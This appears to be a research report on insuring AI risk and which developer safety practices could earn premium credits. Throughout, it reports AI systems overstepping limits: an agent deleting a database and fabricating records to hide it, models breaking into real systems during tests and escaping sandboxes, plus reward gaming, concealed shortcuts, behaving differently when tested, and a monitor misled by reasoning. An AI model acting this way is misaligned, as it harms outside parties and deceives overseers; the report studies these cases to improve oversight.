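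Both sides want more disclosure. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) discusses S.B. 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Trout calls the law a step in the right direction. An insurer could check such reports against a developer's insurance application.

### Exclusions and new AI policies

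Much of the new demand for AI cover comes from companies that use AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes an agent as a system that receives a goal rather than just a prompt, divides the work into subtasks, uses tools and adjusts its approach. Older policies do not fit such systems well. Cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, but Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that agents are raising new questions about when a policy should pay. In one case that involved no hacker, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover it up.

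In March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have not charged for it. Some may also underestimate the risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

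Many insurers are responding to AI risk with exclusions. ISO, the rating organisation whose surveyors grade sprinkler systems, filed optional wording that has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions, and American regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. According to S&P Global, AIG and Great American are among the insurers that asked regulators to let them limit their liability for AI.

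An exclusion reduces moral hazard because the company has to pay for any harm itself, but it treats careful and careless companies alike. ISO's definition covers any machine-based system that learns from data and can create content, including both a program that drafts emails and an agent that moves money.

New policies are filling part of the gap. Some insurers add AI cover to an existing cyber policy, often with a lower limit, and others sell separate AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the cyber insurer introduced a separate AI policy for small and medium-sized businesses in November 2026. AgentInsured's *The 2026 AI Liability Insurance Market Map* (2026), an anonymous guide, counted at least twelve insurers or programmes offering meaningful limits by April and put the start-up Testudo's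 maximum at $9.25 million.

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, and Armilla, a start-up, have sold a narrower product, the performance guarantee. Suppose a vendor promises that its model will read 95% of invoices correctly. The insurer can test the model on a sample of invoices before setting a price, and pays if accuracy later falls below that level. Because the test measures the same accuracy that determines whether the insurer pays, a better result can directly justify a lower premium. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price such guarantees in narrow fields where companies have used AI for some time. Liability cover is harder to price because a claim also depends on who gets hurt, whether they sue and what a court decides.

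For broader cover, insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. This gives the same estimate for a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise documents as for an equally large firm that lets AI agents handle all its customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends charging for use, such as the number of requests sent to a model, much as some motor insurers charge by the mile. This would improve the manual premium, but a credit for safeguards would still need separate evidence.

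### The AIUC-1 standard

AIUC has the most explicit plan for linking an AI premium to an audit. Its standard, AIUC-1, contains more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. A company seeking a certificate must have its practices audited, and AIUC tests its AI agent with thousands of attacks modelled on real incidents. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests every quarter.

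The standards differ in how they treat hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. The comparison below comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Three of its authors disclose that they work for AIUC.

| Standard | Requirement on hallucinations | Test result needed to pass? | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 (from a different ISO, the International Organization for Standardization) | None specifically, only a general duty to define and document checks | No | Probably every five years |
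| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | Recommends ways to measure and reduce them | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | A general control on checking outputs | No | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources | Yes | Quarterly |

AIUC-1 is closest to what a premium credit needs, because it measures how an agent behaves as well as what its owner has documented. However, it is revised frequently. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many for voice agents. Two companies certified a year apart may have met quite different requirements, so an insurer would need to record each control and test score separately to learn from their claims.

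AIUC claims that the cost and availability of its insurance are "tied directly to audit results", as Insurance Journal reported at the company's launch in July 2025. Fortune (2025) was more cautious, reporting chief executive Rune Kvist's view that systems that pass could get better terms, just as drivers pay less for cars with airbags. But car insurers can check their discounts against many years of claims. AIUC has not said how much any control lowers the premium.

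### How much 5,835 tests can prove

The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced the first policy for voice agents backed by AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and the company said the tests confirmed that the agents were robust enough for business use. It did not disclose the share of tests they passed, the premium, the limit or the insurer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the results earned a discount or were simply a condition of getting cover.

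Even a perfect score would leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent test, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a perfect score:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After a perfect score on 5,835 tests, the agent's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.05%, or one in 1,945. At that rate, it would fail more than 500 times a year if it handled a million similar conversations. If the tests were divided equally among the 14 categories, each would have about 417, and the plausible failure rate in any one category would rise to 0.7%.

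Most real customers are not trying to break the agent, so it should fail less often in ordinary use than under attack. But Mindgard points out that many of the scenarios are variations on the same attack, so they are not fully independent and provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. A test programme of this size can identify a poor agent but cannot distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

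This limits how precisely an insurer can price. The pricing formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is roughly

premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

where the adjustments reflect the system's design and safeguards, its sector, and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once. Suppose an agent handles a million calls a year, one call in 500,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $40,000. Expected losses are then $80,000. With factors of 0.85 for good safeguards, 1.2 for a risky sector and 1.1 for simultaneous losses, and a profit margin of 10%, the premium is about $99,700. Without the safeguards it would be $117,300.

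Testing alone could not establish the claim rate in this example, because the insurer would need about 1.5 million tests without a failure to be confident that the rate was below one in 500,000. Applying the factor of 0.85 could also count the same safeguards twice. If the insurer estimated the probability by testing the agent with its safeguards switched on, the estimate already reflects them. Pennsylvania's schedule has a rule against the same kind of double counting.

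Claims data could eventually replace these guesses, but would go out of date quickly. AIUC estimates that public reports of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Reported incidents therefore roughly quadrupled, but incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. An insurer that still charged its 2023 rate per request in 2025 would have charged about five times what the incident rate justified. The exact figures deserve little weight because the data are noisy and a single index combines very different kinds of harm.

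Insurers could learn faster by pooling their claims data. American malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists did this after premiums rose in the 1970s. They studied confidential claims to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted these paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Anesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though the discounts can't explain the whole decline because medicine improved in other ways over the same period.

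### When the evaluator sells the policy

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, collects evidence and writes the reports. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. He adds in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the customer chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company could certify a simple, well-behaved system and leave out a riskier one.

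AIUC's founders answer that they would suffer if certified agents caused losses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that liability insurers put their own capital behind their assessments. The strength of this argument depends on who pays the claims. According to media reports cited by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner such as Beazley reportedly issues the policies and pays the claims, while AIUC designs and sells the policies for a commission that may depend partly on their profitability.

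Suppose AIUC sells a policy for $100,000 and keeps a 20% commission. The customer's expected claims are $120,000, so a strict evaluator would reject it. If AIUC passes the customer anyway, the partner expects to lose $40,000, which is the claims minus its $80,000 share of the premium. If AIUC's commission on its other policies then falls by a quarter of that loss, or $10,000, AIUC still gains $10,000 overall. AIUC would lose money on the sale only if it bore more than half of the partner's loss.

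These percentages are invented. AIUC has a longer-term reason to be strict, since a partner that keeps losing money will leave. The partner could also reduce the conflict by choosing and paying the evaluator itself and having someone else repeat a sample of the tests, as the regulator did in Gujarat.

It is also unclear what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no published procedure for repairs or a grace period. A policy that offers a premium credit would have to state whether a failed test raises the price at once, gives the customer time to fix the fault, or lets the insurer refuse a claim. Without such terms, a customer might treat the first audit as the only one that matters.

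### Companies that use agents and companies that build frontier models

AIUC-1 and most new AI policies are for companies that sell or use agents built on someone else's model. There are many such companies, their losses are often limited, and an insurer can spread the risk across them as it does with shops or factories. Frontier AI developers supply the models those agents run on. Three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of the business market for model access, so one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of insured companies on the same day.

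*Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying model. This protects the insurer, but it leaves out the part of the risk that a frontier developer controls. The exclusion would also be hard to apply. To find out whether a false answer came from the model or from the customer's own software, an investigator might have to run the same prompt on the bare model and check the customer's data and instructions. Without detailed logs, the insurer and customer would probably end up disputing the cause in court.

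AIUC-1 also leaves out controls for model developers. A certificate for a customer-service agent gives some evidence about that agent's filters and permissions, but almost none about how well the model's developer protects the model from theft or tests it for dangerous abilities, so an insurer could not fairly use it to give the developer a credit.

Frontier developers need far larger limits too. S&P Global notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over pirated books. That is as much as 30 policies at the $50 million limit could pay, and the case involved no physical harm. Trout wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for their existing lawsuits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects private insurers to provide limited cover for AI disasters costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that.

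Trout argues that insurers can price rare disasters without much data. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly the right order of magnitude. A government report from the time estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate helped them decide what to charge the industry as a whole. To give one AI developer a larger credit than another, insurers would also need to know which was less likely to cause a disaster, and by how much.

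## Which AI developer practices could justify a credit

A practice justifies charging one frontier AI developer less than another only if the insurer can check it and it lowers the claims the insurer will pay. Credits in older lines of insurance have gone wrong in several ways, and each suggests a test for AI developers' practices.

| Test | What can happen if a practice fails it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe it | Pennsylvania can confirm that a safety committee met, but not that it got a machine repaired |
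| It differs between developers | Once cyber insurers required multi-factor authentication, they could no longer reward it |
| It has a known mechanism or a measured effect on insured harm | British Columbia doubled its rebate for a second certificate that did not shorten time off work |
| It persists between audits | Someone shuts the sprinkler valve after the inspection |
| It is hard to fake | Gujarat's auditors passed plants that exceeded the pollution limit |
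| The law does not already require it | Owners collect a sprinkler credit for obeying the building code |

Insured harm means harm the policy would pay for. A practice could protect the public and still earn no credit if the insurer's policy excludes the harm the practice reduces.

A credit should require all six. A debit can rest on less, because it is easier to establish that a safeguard is missing than to judge how good it is. An auditor can quickly see that a developer has no filter against requests for malware, but needs much longer to judge an existing filter. If nearly every developer has a safeguard, or the law requires it, the base rate already reflects it, and an insurer can fairly charge more to a developer without it. Pennsylvania's underwriters also judged debits much more accurately than credits. Both credits and debits still require a demonstrated link between the practice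 and losses.

Of the six practices below, one supports a credit now and three support a debit for absence.

| Practice | Observable | Differs | Linked to insured harm | Persists | Hard to fake | Goes beyond the law | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of test environments | Yes | Yes | Yes, from incidents | If checked before each run | Yes | Yes | Credit now |
| Security of model weights | Partly | Unknown | In theory | Partly | Partly | Partly | Debit for absence |
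| Misuse safeguards tested by outsiders | Yes | Unknown | In theory | No | Partly | Partly | Debit for absence |
| Independent evaluation before release | Yes | Yes | Not shown | No | Partly | Partly | Neither |
| Incident reporting and speed of repair | Partly | Unknown | In theory | Yes | No | Partly | Debit for absence |
| Named safety responsibility and authority | Partly | Unknown | Not shown in companies | Partly | No | Partly | Neither |

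### What the law already requires

California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased models, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and governs itself. The law lets the developer decide most of the content, so a company can comply by committing to little, as long as it keeps those commitments. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar disclosure duties.

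Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including when a developer should bring in independent evaluators.

If the law requires developers to have a safeguard, it belongs in the base rate, but an insurer can still give a credit for a safeguard that developers only have to describe. The description also gives the insurer free information and a public promise to check. "Partly" in the last of the six test columns means that at least one of these laws covers the practice in general terms without specifying how good it has to be. Frontier developers sell in all three places, so the strictest duty is the sensible baseline. Lawmakers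 are still revising these rules, so an insurer would have to check them again at each renewal.

### Isolation of test environments

Developers test whether a model can hack by giving it exercises in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from everything else. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents shows what can happen when a test environment isn't sealed off from the internet. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The models, all versions of Claude, were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. In seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, they broke into the systems of real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data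 in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

Isolation has a clearer link to insured harm than any other practice on the list, because stolen data and deleted records are ordinary liability losses. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also reports that Anthropic reviewed recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling and found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems. Anthropic made both judgments about itself, though it has signed an agreement with METR, which evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation.

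According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner. An auditor who inspected only the developer's systems would have missed it, so a credit for isolation has to cover contractors too.

In August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside evaluators to follow practices that an insurer could adopt almost unchanged. The sandbox should connect only to the model's own interface, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. The model should first try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision. Evaluators should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models often look for workarounds when a task is impossible. The instructions should state what is off limits, and a monitor should end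 any run in which the model breaks those limits.

Some of these checks work better than others. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, however, hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A closed connection protects outsiders from both models, so an insurer should give it more weight than the wording of the instructions.

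Isolation is also easy to recheck. An auditor can try to reach an outside address from inside a sandbox, and a second auditor can repeat the attempt. If the insurer picks the sandbox at random, the developer can't prepare one specially for the audit.

The weakness is that the protection may not last from one audit to the next. A developer may run thousands of evaluations in between, and one careless configuration can undo it. The credit should therefore depend on an automatic log showing a check before every run. The log would also record precursors to accidents, which insurers could count as nuclear insurers count unplanned shutdowns. Anthropic, for example, found various misconfigurations that its models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

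Even a sealed sandbox can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. That environment was isolated to a different standard than one with an open internet connection. Some tests also need internet access, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it to Mythos 5 when the model took unauthorised actions online. In such tests, safety depends on a monitor that can stop the run. When Anthropic later tested its newest monitors on its own incidents, they reliably detected the behaviour.

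Milder problems led Anthropic to isolate more of its testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, or used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

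Isolating a model in a sandbox during testing supports a credit now, but only on the part of the premium that covers harm from testing, because it doesn't reduce the risk from a model already on sale. If every developer adopts the same checks, insurers should make them a condition of cover and drop the credit.

### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. The way theft could lead to harm is therefore clear, but an insurer has no record of such thefts to use in estimating how likely one is. The insurer would also have to predict whether a court would hold the developer liable for what the thief did.

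The best recent evidence is Anthropic's description of its own security work. In April 2026, the company began a company-wide effort to strengthen its security, partly because its new models were valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy, and could return only after their team met strict criteria.

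An auditor could count the accounts with standing access and test whether the clusters block outbound traffic. Both checks are useful, but a developer could remove access before an audit and restore it afterwards. A low count also doesn't show that the remaining accounts are well protected. Anthropic did not publish the counts or the criteria, so outsiders cannot compare Anthropic with its rivals or tell how much safer the weights became.

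The European Union already requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, and California requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. A developer that lacks basic controls, such as one that lets a single employee copy the weights without approval, should pay more than the base rate. To earn a credit, a developer would need test results from outsiders hired to try to steal the weights, in a form that allows comparison between developers.

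### Misuse safeguards tested by outsiders

Developers filter requests to their models to block help with crimes such as hacking. Misuse is common enough to matter to an insurer. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had stopped what the company called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

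Counts of the misuse operations a developer has disrupted can mislead an insurer, because a developer that rarely looks for misuse will have little to report. To judge a safeguard, the insurer needs to know how much misuse the safeguard misses.

Anthropic has some evidence from its own incidents on how well safety filters work. It runs its cybersecurity tests without the filters that protect released models, so it later replayed the three main incidents through those filters. The filters would have stopped every run almost immediately, because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. Real criminals hide their purpose, so Anthropic also scored the models' actions alone. Each filter flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

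Other safeguards did worse on the same material. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents. A separate monitor that reads the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. An insurer that gave a credit for "monitoring" would treat these two safeguards alike despite their different results.

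All these results come from the company that built the safeguards. Tests by outsiders would be harder to bias, but their results would go out of date quickly, since attackers adapt and developers update filters and models between audits. AIUC-1's quarterly tests partly address this problem for customers' agents, but not for frontier developers.

An insurer should also ask how much of a model's use is exempt from the safeguards. Some of Anthropic's partners can use Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity filters, for purposes such as defensive work. Google's model report also describes a "trusted access" programme. Even if a developer has an excellent filter, most of its misuse risk could come from a few customers who are exempt from it.

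For now, the evidence supports a debit for a developer that sells a capable model without filters or has never let outsiders try to defeat its filters. It doesn't show how much less a developer with well-tested filters would cost to insure.

### Independent evaluation before release

A developer's staff have commercial and personal reasons to find a new model safe, so outside evaluation seems an obvious practice to reward. Some developers already use it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external testing, including tests for chemical and biological risks. METR independently reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The review covered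 models that Anthropic had already deployed, so it is evidence that outside scrutiny is possible, but not that it stops unsafe releases.

The 2026 incidents are a reason for doubt. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never run a test with a hacking exercise that had no solution within bounds and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Outside evaluators might have thought of that test, but they usually have less time and access than the developer's team, so they could easily have missed it too.

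No study has compared losses from independently evaluated models with losses from other models. Until one does, independent evaluation should not earn its own credit. An outside evaluator can still help the insurer by checking claims about isolation, security or safeguards.

### Why test scores are weaker than sprinklers

Unlike a sprinkler head, an AI model can behave differently in use than it did in testing, and it can change considerably within a year.

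*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. If that continued, agents could handle tasks eight times as long by the end of a one-year policy, so an insurer that set its price by testing the model at the start could end up covering a very different one. The paper still recommends using test scores in pricing, in place of claims data that would be out of date, and calls for advisory bodies to develop a rating schedule for AI agents like the ones used for fire protection.

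Models can also recognise tests. Upstox, an Indian stockbroker that also publishes news, quotes Anthropic's finding that suspicion of a test had a "moderate effect" on Claude Opus 4.6, generally making it comply more with safety expectations. Anthropic thought this did not stop it from learning about important problems in the model, but it had not yet found the January 2026 incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

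Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, its newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake, so the test may make them look more dangerous than they would be among real people. An insurer cannot adjust for this by adding a fixed margin to every score, because one model may behave better under test and another worse.

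Scores on related tests are also inconsistent. Anthropic tested its models on the recreated hacking exercise and on separate coding tasks they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to escape the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
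| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

Of the eight models, Mythos 5.1 did best at staying in its sandbox but came sixth in the hacking exercise. Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to attempt an escape but came fourth in the hacking exercise. A developer could therefore earn or lose a credit depending on which test the insurer chose. Mythos 5 did too poorly in the hacking exercise for chance to explain it, but many of the other gaps are small. With about 150 runs per model, a score near 33% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in that exercise could be due to chance.

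The percentages also don't translate into expected claims. Anthropic used an automated auditor that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the company doesn't know how often customers create similar conditions. An insurer could reasonably use such a test to raise questions about a model like Mythos 5, but not to set a precise discount.

### When the measure improves and the behaviour does not

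Rewarding good results on a safety metric can also make the metric less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by reading its reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although part of the problem had only become harder to see. Google uses the case to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

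A premium credit could lead a developer to create the same problem deliberately. If an insurer gave a credit for a low rate of admitted shortcuts, the developer would have a reason to train its models not to admit them. It might also do so by mistake, since Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its runs. Before using any score, an insurer should find out whether the developer trained on it, and should withhold some tests from the developer.

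Training conditions do seem to matter. When a training task has a loophole, models sometimes learn to cheat, for example by fooling the program that grades them. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments with such loopholes, then put it in a simulated exercise based on OpenAI's July incident. The model attacked a simulated version of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models ever did.

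This is stronger causal evidence than most practices on the list have, because the company changed the training and then measured the behaviour. However, it comes from one developer's simulation of an extreme case. The quality control behind it would also be hard to audit. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in production use for repair. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so a low count of open problems could mean either that the environments were good or that reviewers were too quick to dismiss warnings.

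### Incident reporting and speed of repair

In British Columbia's construction audits, incident investigation was among the elements most closely associated with low injury rates. Investigating incidents could help AI developers in the same way. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs that all attacked the same company. If they ran one after another, an alarm during the first could have prevented the other three.

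Anthropic was slow to detect incidents. It took about seven months to find the one in January. The other break-ins began in April, and Anthropic found them in July during a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test, and that the company noticed two months later. Anthropic was much faster once it had a reason to look, disclosing the first three break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

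Legal deadlines do little about such delays because they start when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records could overlook every incident and still meet them. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. California's definition of an incident also mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a break-in that only exposed data.

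A debit for each reported incident would further discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access, including the January incident. The company later scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious. An insurer that charged per incident would have charged Anthropic for its fourth incident only because the company kept looking. Ontario's employers responded to a similar incentive by managing their claims.

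An insurer could base a credit on how quickly a developer finds incidents. It could plant realistic fake transcripts of incidents among the real transcripts, without telling the monitoring team, and time how long the team takes to raise an alarm. This would reward the developer for searching harder. The insurer should also time repairs and review a sample of the warnings that staff dismissed, because closing warnings unread is the quickest way to improve the average response time.

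Until insurers have results from such tests, they should apply a debit to developers that keep no searchable records of what their models did, or have no process for telling the people affected. A credit for speed would depend on dates that the developer supplies.

### A named person with the authority to stop a release

A developer could earn a credit for having a head of safety who can halt a profitable product. Many organisations have a head of safety, but fewer may have one with that authority. The rationale for the credit is that when everyone shares responsibility for safety, each person may leave it to someone else.

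*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on AI agents. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, and even if everyone else was discharged at $500, the average cost would be $1,445.

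Teams of agents generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models.

The researchers then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. Across the models, this raised the share of cases that teams caught by 26 percentage points over ordinary teams, about enough to match a single agent. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Neither telling every coder to take personal responsibility nor making coders refer concerns to the manager brought teams up to the single agent's level.

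In the records of the runs, ordinary teams tested the finished program less often than teams with a safety lead, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it. These differences seem to explain why the safety lead helped, accounting for 76% of the benefit.

The lead's results were uneven with two of the five models. In a second task, building a news recommender, a lead alone helped inconsistently. The lead and the specification together helped more reliably but only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6.

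Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of AI agents, all running on Claude, rather than companies. An agent given authority over every file doesn't have a career to protect or face pressure from a chief executive to launch, as an employee might. The study is relevant to developers that use teams of agents for their own work, and an insurer could ask how those teams assign responsibility. For human organisations, it only suggests looking for a person who can act on a problem as well as report it.

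Decisions to discard or pause work are better evidence of real authority than an organisation chart, which only shows who holds it on paper. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was gaming its rewards, and it later paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. An auditor could ask who made such decisions, who objected and how long they took. But a developer with few problems would also have few pauses, so counting them would be misleading. Named authority does not justify a credit or a debit until someone links it to companies' losses.

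### How deep an audit has to go

Outsiders cannot see most of these practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. Two of the paper's many authors work for the insurer AIUC, which would benefit from such audits.

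The proposal ranks audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the developer | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on the developer's word | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
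| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All of this, with enough certainty to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

The access an auditor needs depends on the level and scope of the audit. It can include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Sensitive material could stay on the developer's premises, where a few auditors would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

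An AAL-1 audit might be enough to check one sandbox. The security of model weights, incident records and the authority to stop a release involve the whole company, so they need an audit closer to AAL-2. No audit available today can rule out deception by a determined developer. Insurers should therefore start with practices that an auditor can test directly, such as isolation, and should recheck each credited practice and penalize false claims.

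Brundage and colleagues also want to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors. They recommend standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for staff who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat's central fund is one such method.

A conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so the proposal combines periodic reviews of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring of fast-changing ones. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review, and a finding would lapse automatically once a key assumption behind it stopped being true.

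An insurance credit would have to lapse in the same way, but Pennsylvania's schedule rules would not allow this without the customer's consent. An AI developer's policy would need to state from the start which changes end the credit, such as a new model or a missed sandbox check, and how much extra premium the developer then owes.

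## A worked credit schedule for an AI developer

Only one of the six practices supports a credit today, so a defensible schedule for frontier AI developers would be short and consist mostly of debits. In the schedule below, the evidence supports the choice of practices, but the percentages, developers and costs are fictional.

The insurer first splits the premium into two parts. The testing part pays for harm a model causes while the developer or its contractors are testing it. The main part pays for everything else, including misuse of released models and theft of their weights.

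| What the auditor finds | Part of premium affected | Adjustment | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation before every test run, including contractors' runs | Testing | 20% credit, before allowing for audit error | A run starts without a logged check |
| No basic controls on who can copy model weights | Main | 10% debit | An auditor confirms the controls |
| No misuse filters, or none that outsiders have tested | Main | 10% debit | Outsiders complete a test |
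| No searchable records, or no process for telling people affected by an incident | Both | 10% debit | An auditor confirms both |

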